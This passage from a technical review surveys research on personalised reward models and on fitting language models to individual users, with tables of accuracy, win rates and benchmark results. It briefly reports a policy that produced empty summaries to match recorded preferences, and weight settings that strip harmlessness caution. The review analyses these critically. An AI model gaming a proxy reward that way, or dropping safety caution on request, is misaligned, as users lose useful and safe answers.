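A reward model for one user can improve on a shared one only if the user consistently disagrees with other people. Dong and colleagues call the possible improvement the *room for personalisation*. It is the gap between the shared model's accuracy and the user's own consistency, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. Simulated users are perfectly consistent, so their limit is 100%. For people, they suggest a limit of at most 90%, based on reliability standards for surveys rather than repeated choices by the annotators.

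A shared model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 81% to 87% of the time on TL;DR, so personalisation could improve accuracy by only 3 to 9 points. The possible improvement is 41 to 49 points on P-SOUPS and, depending on the user, 7 to 67 points on Personal-LLM.

The prediction holds only for this ideal shared model. The shared model that Dong and colleagues trained was right 64% of the time on TL;DR and 74% on Personal-LLM, which leaves 26 points of room for improvement on both. Yet the best personalised method improved on it by 4 points on TL;DR and 14 on Personal-LLM. Most of the shared model's errors on TL;DR came from failing to learn what the annotators agreed on, and knowing which annotator is choosing does little to correct those errors.

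A reward model should also lose more when there is more room for personalisation. If the model gives probability $p$ to the choice a user made, the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the reward gap has magnitude $1-p$. This is 0.1 for a choice the model gave 90% probability and 0.9 for one it gave 10%. Training a general-purpose reward model on a user with common tastes therefore changes it little, while training it on a user with unusual tastes makes larger changes to parameters it also uses to judge reasoning and safety.

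### How well each method fitted its users

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods, using Meta's LLaMA-2-7B as the base for the reward models they trained. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly with the most training data.

| Method | How it uses information about the user | Personal-LLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | Not at all | 62 | 65 | 51 |
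| Shared model | Not at all; trains on everyone's choices | 74 | 64 | 49 |
| Conditional model | Adds the user's ID to the prompt | 72 | 61 | 50 |
| Retrieval | Shows a language model three of the user's past choices on similar prompts | 51 | 49 | 48 |
| Variational preference learning | Compresses the user's choices into a hidden variable | 74 | 64 | 62 |
| Group preference optimisation (GPO) | Practises on many users how to predict choices from a few examples | 81 | 59 | 51 |
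| Individual models | Trains one model per user | 86 | 62 | 80 |
| Personalised reward model | Learns a vector for each user, with a loss that mixes user-specific and shared terms | 88 | 68 | 86 |

Individual models are a strong baseline, and only the personalised reward model beat them on all three datasets, by 2 to 6 points. Its advantage comes from learning what users have in common, which requires data. With only 1,000 comparisons from P-SOUPS, it was right 55% of the time, compared with 74% for the individual models. On TL;DR, the existing reward model, without any training, did better than six of the other seven methods.

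A method can have high average accuracy and still predict an unusual user's choices poorly. In Personal-LLM, user 8 agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The shared model predicted this user's choices correctly 35% of the time, so reversing its predictions would have given 65% accuracy. An individual model reached 71%. The personalised reward model, despite its higher average, reached only 57%, probably because the shared part of its training pulled it towards the other seven users' preferences. GPO did best for user 8, at 81%, but fell below 50% for two others. Variational preference learning had the same accuracy as the shared model for every user, which suggests that it had learned nothing about their individual preferences.

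Individual models were less accurate than the shared model for two of the eight users, by 2 and 5 points. A user with ordinary tastes gains little from a separate model and loses the benefit of other people's data.

Dong and colleagues tested several methods on new users, with 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from each user. GPO was right 83% of the time with 30 comparisons and 85% with 100 or 300, which matched an individual model trained on the full dataset. The shared model stayed at 74%, and fine-tuning it on the new user's choices lowered its accuracy to 71–73%. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user gave 73–75%. All of these new users were simulated and chose with perfect consistency, so 30 of their choices contain more information than 30 from a person who sometimes hesitates or clicks carelessly.

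### Changes in chat, reasoning and safety

To test capability, Dong and colleagues started from an existing reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning. They fine-tuned it separately for each user and tested the resulting models on the original RewardBench, where a reward model must pick the better of two answers. They also tested shared and conditional versions. The first row below gives the starting scores in per cent, and the other rows give changes in points.

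| Training | Accuracy on users' choices | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51–65 | 96 | 60 | 84 | 92 |
| TL;DR, individual | 0 | +1 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| TL;DR, shared | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −5 |
| Personal-LLM, individual | +15 | −2 | −5 | −1 | −4 |
| Personal-LLM, shared | +11 | −5 | −13 | −9 | −9 |
| P-SOUPS, individual | +15 | −20 | −2 | −7 | −10 |
| P-SOUPS, shared | −2 | −31 | −11 | −26 | −22 |

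On TL;DR, the only dataset with human users, individual models neither lost nor gained anything in this test. The lack of a loss is consistent with the small room for personalisation there, but subject matter could also explain it. TL;DR contains only summaries, while the other two datasets contain general requests closer to those in RewardBench. Three datasets are too few to separate the effects of disagreement and subject matter.

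In Dong and colleagues' results, the shared model lost more capability than the individual models did on every dataset and in every category. The damage therefore came from fine-tuning on these comparisons, and training a separate model for each user reduced it. This complicates their conclusion that fitting individual preferences can damage core capabilities.

Contradictory labels are a likely reason the shared model's reasoning score fell to 58% on P-SOUPS, not far above chance. When users split evenly on a pair, training pulls the two answers' scores together, and thousands of such pairs train a reward model to stop distinguishing between answers. An individual model is trained on only one user's choices, so it gets a consistent signal.

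The same gain in fit also came with different losses on different datasets. Individual models gained 15 points of accuracy on both simulated datasets, but lost 20 points in chat on P-SOUPS and only 2 on Personal-LLM. The Personal-LLM users are reward models of the kind RewardBench was built to test, so fitting them should interfere less with what RewardBench measures.

### What "up to 20%" refers to

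According to the abstract, personalisation can introduce "up to 20% safety misalignment"; in the introduction, the decline is up to 20% on safety and reasoning benchmarks. In the detailed results, however, the individual models' 20-point drop is in chat, and their largest drop in safety is 10 points. The conditional model's safety score fell by 22 points on P-SOUPS, as did the shared model's, but the conditional model predicted users' choices only 50% of the time, so it had not learned their preferences.

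The 10-point drop means that the individual reward models picked the less safe answer in 18 of 100 pairs, up from 8. Dong and colleagues trained no policy on these models, so nobody knows how many more unsafe answers a user would have seen. Malik and colleagues found that reward models with very different RewardBench scores could lead to equally good PPO policies, which is a reason not to estimate the increase in unsafe answers from the 10-point drop.

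Some of the chat loss may reflect user preferences rather than lost ability. A reward model that has correctly learned that its user wants unfriendly answers should give a warm reply a lower score, and RewardBench may count that as an error. Rescoring the chat pairs by each user's own criterion would show how much of the 20-point drop this explains. Results for each user would also help, because the published averages could reflect one badly affected model and several intact ones. User preference is a less convincing explanation for the 7-point drop in reasoning.

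The test may also understate how much a reward model loses by fitting a user closely. On P-SOUPS, the individual models in this test predicted 66% of their users' choices, while those in the main comparison reached 80%. Dong and colleagues didn't run RewardBench on the better-fitted models.

### Reward models that learn how to adapt

Few users will supply the thousands of comparisons that a personalised reward model needs, and a larger general-purpose reward model is no substitute. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the 20-billion-parameter version of one open reward model matched individual preferences less well than the 7-billion-parameter version in all three subject areas.

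Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, instead use meta-learning, which trains a model to learn quickly from a few examples. Their method, meta reward modelling, writes user $u$'s reward as a weighted sum of $K$ functions that all users share:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

They use only two functions, so fitting a new user means finding two numbers. Training repeats the following steps:

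1. Start each user in a small batch from common weights $w_0$.
2. Take one gradient step on a tenth of the user's comparisons, which gives the personal weights $w_u$.
3. Measure the error of $w_u$ on the user's other comparisons.
4. Adjust $w_0$ and the shared functions to reduce that error.

The third step tests the adapted weights, so training favours a starting point from which one step of adaptation helps. The fourth step gives more weight to users with a large error $L$ by multiplying each error by $\sigma\big((L-\tau)/\gamma\big)$, where $\tau$ is a threshold, set here at the median error, and $\gamma = 0.5$. A user whose error is 0.5 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.73, and one whose error is 0.5 below it gets 0.27.

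Cai and colleagues tested the method on 1,287 people from PRISM, with about six conversations each, and on 40 TL;DR annotators. They held out half the people as new users. The table shows average accuracy over all users, in per cent, with up to 100 training comparisons per TL;DR annotator.

| Method | PRISM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 64.4 | 67.8 |
| GPO | 64.2 | 68.0 |
| Meta reward modelling, first version of the underlying model | 64.9 | 68.8 |
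| Meta reward modelling, newer version | 65.3 | 69.6 |

The fairest estimate of the gain from meta-learning is 0.5 points on PRISM and 1.0 on TL;DR, because most of the rival methods used the first version of the underlying reward model. The gain is small but reliable across 20 random splits of the users. The method worked as well for new users as for those in the training set, as intended.

GPO's results suggest that tests with simulated users can overstate the benefit of personalisation. GPO beat the shared model by 9 points when Dong and colleagues gave it 30 choices from a simulated new user. With real people, it was 0.2 points worse on one dataset and 0.2 points better on the other. Real users may differ less from one another than simulated ones do, or their choices may be too noisy to reveal the differences.

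Accuracy for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users was 37.9%, worse than guessing, even after training gave extra weight to difficult users, which raised it by less than a percentage point. Chance probably explains part of the low figure, because Cai and colleagues selected the worst tenth by test results and each user had only a few test conversations.

Cai and colleagues measured only how well the reward model predicted users' choices, and did not test for a loss of capability. They trained no policy on the model and placed no safety constraint on the personal rewards. They also warn that a reward learned from a few narrow choices is easier for a policy to exploit. The design offers some protection, because two users' rewards can differ only in how they weight the same two functions. But a user's choices could still reduce the weight of one function, even if it carries most of the information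 about safety.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, report that making a reward model easier to adapt can lower its accuracy on pooled preferences. Their model combines several small scorers, called experts, with a router that weights them for each prompt. Extra training terms push the experts to specialise. Adjusting the router on 50 examples of a new set of preferences raised accuracy by 25.8 points with these terms and by 9.6 points without them. But the specialised model was less accurate than the ordinary one on pooled preferences from a different dataset (70.2% against 72.9%), largely because the router often chose the wrong expert.

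### Later tests on trained policies

No published study appears to have trained policies on reward models like Dong and colleagues' and then measured the policies' reasoning and safety. The closest test is Apple's *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026). It changed GRPO to compare a response's reward with the past average for users of the same type, instead of with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. Wang, Peters and colleagues trained two models on four tasks, such as predicting the next film a person would watch and writing reviews in a persona's style, and ran MMLU before and after training.

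On MMLU, Qwen3-8B started at 71.29% and changed by at most 0.06 points, while Gemma-2B started at 57.27% and lost between 0.01 and 0.60 points. These small changes are good evidence that the runs did not erase general knowledge, but weak evidence against the tax that Dong and colleagues measured. The rewards came from correct predictions and similarity to reference texts, so there was no learned reward model to distort. Each "user" was also a group rather than an individual, and MMLU doesn't test safety.

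*P-GenRM* (2026) trained policies against a learned personalised reward model, using both GRPO and DPO. Its 8-billion-parameter policies scored above 70-billion-parameter models on fit to users' past preferences. This result shows that personalised training helped, but it does not measure what the policies lost elsewhere.

Outside preference training, the effect seems to depend on how much of the model changes. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (2025) used small, targeted parameter edits to add individual users' preferences to a model, and its scores on factual questions, school mathematics and logical inference stayed about the same. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) trained a small model on one person's collected texts, which made it worse at following instructions. The paper notes that training on a narrow body of text without general data is a known cause of such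 losses.

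## Experiments on training a language model to fit individual users

Users see a language model's answers, not a reward model's scores, so researchers have tried several ways to make those answers fit one person's preferences. Some train the language model on each user's choices, some steer an unchanged model with a personal reward, and some average several models that each fit one preference. Methods that change the language model less can erase less of its general capability, but steering can make even an unchanged model's answers worse.

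### P-RLHF: a learned embedding for each user

A separate policy for every user would require a training run and a copy of the model for each one. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with P-RLHF, in which all users share one policy and only a small *user embedding* differs. A language model turns each word or word fragment of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. The user embedding is a few extra lists in the same format, usually ten, placed in front of the prompt. Training can set them to any values. Like AIHF, P-RLHF trains two models together, but the second is a model of the users instead of a reward model.

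In the simplest version, user $i$ has the embedding $e_i = e_0 + o_i$, where $e_0$ is shared by all users and $o_i$ is a personal offset. A new user gets $e_0$ alone. Another version, for large groups of users, makes each embedding a weighted mix of a few shared ones, so there are fewer numbers to learn per user. If users have written descriptions of themselves, the policy also takes those as input.

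The training loss is a personalised form of DPO, called P-DPO. For an embedding $e$, let

$$m(e) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x,e)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x,e)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Training then minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\log\sigma(m(e_i)) + (1-\alpha)\log\sigma(m(e_0))\big].$$

The first term fits each choice to the user who made it, while the second fits the same choice regardless of who made it. At $\alpha = 0$ the method is essentially ordinary DPO, and at $\alpha = 1$ the policy is never trained to answer with the generic embedding alone.

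If an embedding could control the policy completely, the value of $\alpha$ between those extremes wouldn't matter. The policy would match each user's taste when given that user's embedding and the pooled taste when given the generic one, so both terms would reach their minimum. The terms compete only because they change the same shared parameters.

Li and colleagues took comparisons of Reddit summaries from ten annotators, about 2,300 each, and replaced the real choices so that seven annotators always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each policy, trained from the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, ranked the two summaries as the annotator did.

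| Training | Seven who prefer longer | Three who prefer shorter | All ten | New annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.8 | 25.1 | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| P-DPO, α = 0.5 | 89.3 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 55.3 |
| P-DPO, α = 1 | 92.4 | 95.2 | 93.5 | 54.9 |

Dropping the shared term ($\alpha = 1$) raised accuracy by 2.5 points for known users and lowered it by about half a point for new users by the end of training. The larger problem was that accuracy for new users swung widely during training, so the result depended on when training stopped. Their accuracy was low in every run, given that always choosing the longer summary would have been right about 64% of the time. Li and colleagues compared only these two values of $\alpha$. Both terms of the loss use the same preference data, so the shared term helps preserve the preferences users have in common, but nothing in the loss preserves arithmetic or factual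 recall.

For the three annotators who preferred shorter summaries, the trained policy ended its reply immediately, leaving the summary empty. Li and colleagues count this as the ideal result. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who always picks the shorter text has an unlimited reward for brevity, and the policy correctly extrapolated from that preference to empty summaries, which the training data did not contain. But a person who picks the shorter of two decent summaries still wants a summary. The policy fit the recorded choices almost perfectly and lost the ability to summarize for these users.

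Li and colleagues also trained on comparisons from the six GPT-4-simulated users of P-SOUPS, with more than 8,000 comparisons per user. GPT-4 preferred P-DPO's answers to those of ordinary DPO 91% of the time. P-DPO won 70% of the time against the untrained model with the user's preference stated in its prompt, but only 48% of the time for the user who wanted very informative answers.

In the test closest to real use, Llama 3 8B was trained on PRISM and GPT-4o played the user. Three versions of P-DPO won between 62% and 66% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, but the test had only 76 samples from 20 people and counted ties as wins for both sides. A fourth version, which did not use users' written descriptions, won 51% on those 20 people and 65% on a larger set of 70, which suggests the small test was noisy.

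One PRISM user wrote that drinking alcohol is not a sin. The answer this user had picked in the dataset contained warnings about health problems and accidents. P-DPO's answer contained a comment that views differ between cultures and a question about why the user held this one. Li and colleagues call the first answer preachy and judge the second the better fit because the user had asked for a good listener. P-DPO's answer has no health information, but a win rate for personal fit can't measure that difference. None of their experiments tested knowledge, reasoning or safety.

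### PReF: a personal reward from a few answers

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, a method that personalizes answers without changing the language model's parameters. Like Cai and colleagues' meta reward modelling, PReF writes a user's reward as a weighted sum of shared base rewards. A network first learns the base rewards from many users' comparisons, together with those users' weights. The network then stays fixed, so only a new user's weights are unknown, and ordinary logistic regression can estimate them from a few choices. PReF also chooses which questions to ask the new user and uses the resulting reward to produce answers.

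PReF asks about whatever it knows least. Let $d$ be the difference between two responses in their base rewards, and let $d_1, \dots, d_t$ be the differences in the pairs that the user has already judged. The information so far is

$$H = cI + \sum_{s=1}^{t} \sigma'(\lambda\cdot d_s)\,d_s d_s^{\top},$$

where $c$ is a small constant, $I$ the identity matrix and $\lambda$ the current estimate of the user's weights. The next pair is the one with the largest $\sqrt{d^{\top}H^{-1}d}$. Suppose that there are two base rewards, for length and formality, that $c = 1$, and that the user has judged four pairs that differed by 2 in length and not at all in formality. If each was a toss-up under the current estimate, $\sigma'$ is 0.25 and each pair adds 1 to the entry for length, which rises to 5. The uncertainty about a pair that differs by 1 in length is now $\sqrt{1/5}$, or 0.45. For a pair that differs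 by 1 in formality it is still 1, so PReF asks about formality. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

PReF can use the personal reward for best-of-N sampling or for adjusting the language model's probabilities during generation. Neither method changes the model's parameters, so PReF can't erase anything the model has learned. But it can still select a wrong answer because that answer is brief, or select one that the personal reward overrates.

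Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer judged 30 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the first 15 judgments to estimate that volunteer's weights. In the other 15 pairs, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a version tailored to the volunteer. The tailored answer won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. (This test used 15 answers per user, not the ten given in the paper's summary.) It is encouraging that the base rewards worked for people at all, since they came entirely from simulated users.

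The study didn't compare these answers with ones tailored to somebody else, so part of the 67% may come from changes that most people would like. In simulations, which offer a better comparison, PReF's win rate was about 10 points higher than a shared reward model's for users based on PRISM, and more than 25 points higher for users with invented traits. The study also didn't check whether the tailored answers were as accurate as the defaults.

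### Learning from users' own conversations

Few people will complete a questionnaire, but many complain when an answer is wrong. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classified the messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of users' messages, the person asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, such as a request for more detail.

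Their approach, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), first has a language model summarise each user's history as a short *persona*. It then builds preference pairs in one of two ways:

- With user-guided rewrites, the model revises its answer in the light of the user's complaint, and the revision counts as preferred to the original.
- With user-based rewards, the model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model that reads the persona picks the best and the worst.

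In both cases, DPO trains the policy on the pairs, with the persona in its prompt. Jin and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B and tested on 100 users whose later conversations they had held back. They used OpenAI's o3 to compare each answer with ChatGPT's original answer. The table gives win rates in per cent, first without and then with the persona in the test prompt.

| Training | Personalisation | Instruction following |
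|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 / 39.8 | 30.6 / 29.2 |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 52.5 / 54.6 | 41.3 / 40.4 |
| Rewards that ignore the user | 52.7 / 54.2 | 43.3 / 42.8 |
| User-guided rewrites | 54.6 / 62.5 | 45.5 / 44.5 |
| User-based rewards | 61.0 / 62.3 | 46.8 / 44.7 |

Adding the persona to the prompt raised personalisation but lowered instruction following in all five comparisons. The losses were small, between 0.5 and 2.1 points, and were reported without error estimates. Training on personal rewards showed no such trade-off, raising personalisation by 8.3 points and instruction following by 3.5 compared with training on rewards that ignore the user.

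Models trained with personal rewards and models trained with rewards that ignore the user scored about the same on two public tests of instruction following. The length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval were 77.9% and 77.0%, and the scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, were 64.3 and 64.4. This is good evidence that personal rewards needn't make a model worse at following other people's instructions. However, a language model judged both tests, so the scores reflect general preference for an answer more than its correctness.

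Jin and colleagues also report a gain in reasoning, but it comes from a separate training run with no personas and no real users. They took 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems and simulated a user who pointed out where the mistake was, without correcting it. The model then trained on its own revisions. Average accuracy on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, and all four scores improved. The run shows that a hint about where an error lies can improve reasoning. Jin and colleagues give no reasoning scores for the personalised models, so the result doesn't show whether those models kept their reasoning ability.

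Much of the improvement in the personalised runs also depended on general quality. Before training, the researchers discarded revisions that the reward model scored below the original answer, along with pairs of low overall quality. User-guided rewrites improved the overall user rating by about 23 points with this filter, but by only 2.5 without it. Users' complaints are a noisy signal, and some users ask for changes that make the answer worse.

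### Merging policies that each serve one taste

Some systems let users state what they want as a mixture of known objectives. Jang and colleagues trained six policies with PPO, one for each preference in their P-SOUPS dataset. Their method averages the parameters of the policies that match a user's preferences, so a user who wants simple, concise and friendly answers gets the average of the three matching policies. Six training runs cover eight combinations, and adding two more policies, for sassy and sarcastic styles, raised the total to 16.

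Jang and colleagues mainly compared the merged policies with a single policy trained on every combination of preferences, with the user's preferences written in the prompt. GPT-4 ranked the merged policies first, with an average win rate of 55.2% against all other methods, compared with 52.5% for the single policy. Human judges favored the single policy, which had an average win rate of 58.7%, compared with 55.3% for the merged policies. All these figures come from 50 prompts, which Jang and colleagues had also used to decide which version of each policy to keep.

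They also asked GPT-4 which answers were better in general, without mentioning personal preferences. Ordinary RLHF won, a result they describe as "no free lunch". The merged policies did about as well as the model before preference training, which did much worse when its prompt listed the preferences. The test measures how much fitting one user lowers an average judge's opinion of the answers, but not whether the merged policies lost any abilities.

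Averaging finished policies can also miss the best compromise, as Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show with a model that has only two parameters, $x$ and $y$. The two rewards are

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2.$$

The first reward is highest at $(1, 1)$ and the second at $(3, -1)$. A user who weights them equally should get $(2, -0.6)$, where the average reward is −2.6. Merging the two specialised solutions gives $(2, 0)$, where the average reward is −3.5. Merging weights both solutions equally, but the second reward is four times as sensitive to $y$, so the best compromise lies closer to its optimum.

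Xie and colleagues address this by training each policy on a mixture of rewards. If one policy trains on 60% of $r_1$ and 40% of $r_2$, and the other on the reverse, their average is about $(2, -0.58)$, which is almost ideal. For other users, the system finds the combination of the two training mixtures that equals the desired weights. Someone who wants 80% of the first reward and 20% of the second gets twice the first policy's parameters minus the second's, which is extrapolation and therefore riskier than averaging.

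The Llama 2 7B experiments measured success by hypervolume, the area of the reward plot that a method's policies dominate, measured from a fixed corner. Mixed training raised hypervolume from 1.06 to 1.24 for harmlessness against helpfulness, and from 0.61 to 1.12 for two qualities of summaries. Some of this gain may come from an extra step that pushes the merged policy further from its supervised starting point. Reward models supplied the scores, with some checks by GPT-4 but no human evaluation.

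### MAESTRO: training on the weightings that go worst

Merging requires a trained policy for every objective. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a single policy and write the weight of each objective into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Earlier methods of this kind drew the training weights from a fixed distribution, but no single distribution worked well for every pair of objectives. Training on weights near an even split gave good results for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the resulting model could barely vary the balance between humour and helpfulness.

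Their method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution during training. Let $J_w(\pi)$ be the average reward, weighted by $w$, when the prompt asks for the weights $w$. MAESTRO aims for

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\big[J_w(\pi)\big],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of weights. Each round has two steps. The first shifts $p$ towards weights on which the current policy scores badly, and the second trains the policy with PPO on weights drawn from the new $p$. Limits on $p$ stop it from settling on a single weighting.

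The table compares MAESTRO with Bone Soups and with Rewarded Soups, which merges single-objective policies as Jang and colleagues did. Each cell gives the hypervolume, then the reward at the weighting where the method did worst.

| Method | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Good and faithful summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 / 0.29 | 5.54 / 0.35 | 0.92 / −0.27 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 / 0.41 | 6.98 / 0.67 | 1.47 / −0.18 |
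| MAESTRO | 10.59 / 0.76 | 8.87 / 1.08 | 1.48 / −0.28 |

MAESTRO did clearly better than Bone Soups on both assistant tasks and about as well on summaries, where the two objectives hardly conflict. It took 8.95 GPU hours on the first task, less than half as long as either merging method, while training a separate policy for each of 11 weightings took 102 hours. When Lee and colleagues ran Bone Soups without its extra extrapolation step, it still beat Rewarded Soups, so training on mixtures helps by itself.

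Lee and colleagues also rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness answers with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, which suggests that it hadn't merely exploited the reward models it was trained on. The researchers didn't test knowledge or reasoning, and they didn't run a human evaluation.

When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, MAESTRO's policy lists deer, ducks and turkeys if the prompt specifies 100% helpfulness. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, it adds a reminder to check local laws and get a licence. At 100% harmlessness, it refuses to answer. A user who can set these weights can therefore remove the caution as well as increase it. Gârbacea's proposal to keep safety the same for everyone would mean fixing the harmlessness weight and letting users adjust only the others.

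### Does a better personal reward produce better text?

PReF and similar methods rest on the assumption that the more accurately a reward model predicts a user's choices, the better it will steer the language model. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with reward-guided decoding. At each step, the system takes the language model's most likely next words and picks the one with the highest $\log\pi + \lambda r$, where $\pi$ is the word's probability under the language model, $r$ is the personal reward and $\lambda$ is the reward's weight.

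The first experiment tested whether this combined score ranks a user's preferred response above the rejected one. Across methods, the reward model's accuracy correlated only weakly with the accuracy of the combined score, with a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.08 to 0.31 on Reddit summaries and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. A $\tau$ of 0.1 means that the method with the more accurate reward model also has the more accurate combined score in only 55% of method pairs.

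Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP to test how well a model writes for a user, as well as how well it ranks two existing texts, so the benchmark includes what each user actually wrote. The users are researchers, and the prompts are abstracts of their papers. The preferred response is the author's own title, and the rejected response is the title of a paper with a similar abstract. The benchmark has 485 authors for training and 126 new ones, with about 49 comparisons each. The main measure, ROUGE-1, scores how many words a generated title shares with the real one.

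The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The middle column shows how often each reward model rated the titles it had guided above unguided ones.

| Method | Accuracy on users' choices (%) | Win rate by its own reward (%) | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | 45.5 |
| Shared reward model | 85.0 | 99.9 | 46.0 |
| LoRE (weighted base rewards) | 65.6 | 73.7 | 46.0 |
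| LoRE, alternative training | 85.0 | 96.3 | 41.1 |
| PReF | 51.5 | 55.5 | 45.8 |
| Variational preference learning | 43.6 | 48.4 | 37.6 |
| Eight of the user's comparisons in the prompt | – | – | 47.4 |
| Eight retrieved comparisons in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

The shared reward model and LoRE differed by 19 points in accuracy but produced equally good titles. Across all nine reward models, the correlation between accuracy and ROUGE-1 was negative at every model size, from −0.11 to −0.15. With only nine methods, these values can't be distinguished from zero, but they rule out the strong positive link that the field has assumed. The middle column also shows why earlier papers could report success. When each reward model judged the text it had guided, the shared model had a win rate of 99.9%, though its ROUGE-1 gain was only half a point.

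Putting the user's comparisons in the prompt as examples worked best, and choosing those on the most similar abstracts worked better than choosing at random. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, examples beat every reward model, but the smallest model, with 0.5 billion, wrote slightly worse titles with examples than without.

However, Pref-LaMP is a weak test of personal taste. The rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a reward model can often reject it by checking which title matches the abstract. That would explain why a shared model that had no information about the author reached 85%. Examples in the prompt may likewise teach the model what scientific paper titles look like in general. A run with another author's titles as examples would separate this effect from learning the author's taste, but Rezk and colleagues don't include one.

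PReF's poor result also needs qualifying. Rezk and colleagues had to alter the method to score unfinished text, and PReF learns its base rewards best when several users judge the same pair, whereas each pair in Pref-LaMP belongs to one author. P-DPO, which changes the policy directly, scored 40.7. The paper lists this figure for all four model sizes, so it probably comes from the smallest model, which scored 40.3 without personalisation.

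On PRISM's full test set, the shared reward model predicted new users' choices 64.5% of the time, and the best personalised one 62.7%. Cai and colleagues found that personalisation helped on the same dataset, but only by half a point. For real people with few recorded choices, developers still have little to gain from a personal reward model, and a prompt with examples is a cheaper place to start.

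### What each method needs, and what its developers tested

None of the studies below tested a model on a knowledge or reasoning benchmark both before and after training it on individual users' preferences, so any loss of general capability from these methods remains unmeasured.

| Method | Data from each user | What training changes | Test of general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-DPO | A handful of comparisons (PRISM) to about 9,000 (P-SOUPS) | The shared policy and a small embedding per user | None |
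| PReF | 5 to 20 answers | Base rewards, then a few weights per user; the language model stays fixed | None |
| RLHI | Past conversations | The shared policy, which reads a persona | Instruction following; reasoning only in a separate run without personas |
| Personalized Soups | A choice among stated preferences | One policy per preference | General helpfulness, judged by GPT-4 |
| Bone Soups | Weights on stated objectives | One policy per objective, each on mixed rewards | None beyond the objectives, which included factuality in one task |
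| MAESTRO | Weights on stated objectives | One policy, which reads the weights | None beyond the objectives |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | Eight comparisons, from about 49 | Nothing | None |

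## Tests that add user preferences to the prompt

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users save preferences, which the system adds to the prompt. Researchers can simulate this by giving one model the same question with and without a preference. The model's parameters are the same in both cases, so an error that appears only with the preference can't come from forgetting. Training may still contribute to the error, since supervised fine-tuning and RLHF taught the model how far to adapt an answer to what a user seems to want.

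### Correct answers lost and gained

Okite and colleagues used 7,208 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. They paired each question with a preference, such as a wish for practical examples, that should change how an answer reads but not which option is right. Their *breakage rate* $b$ is the share of a model's correct answers that became wrong when they added the preference.

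This rate ignores wrong answers that became right. Those can be worked out from another figure in the paper, the performance variation

$$v = 1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

where $A$ is the set of questions the model answered correctly without a preference and $B$ the set it answered correctly with one. As a share of $A$, the gains are $\frac{1-b}{1-v}-1$. The table gives both as percentages of the answers that were right without a preference.

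| Model | Lost | Gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.0 | 3.8 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.6 | 4.7 | −0.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.8 | 5.9 | −4.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.5 | 5.0 | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 16.0 | −0.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.3 | 12.7 | −13.6 |
| Janus 7B | 21.9 | 44.4 | +22.5 |

For GPT-4.1 and the two Llama models, gains offset nearly all the losses, so adding the preference reduced the stability of answers more than their accuracy. Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini got clearly worse. In three of the four model families with two sizes, the larger model lost less. Janus is a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on prompts that contain user preferences, so it was probably less familiar with prompts that lack them. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

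Much of the breakage had little to do with satisfying the preference. When the researchers instead added five irrelevant preferences, on topics such as vegan skincare and team-building retreats, Llama 3.3 70B lost 5.5% of its correct answers and Mistral 7B lost 20.6%. They didn't test neutral text of the same length, which would have shown whether the personal content mattered.

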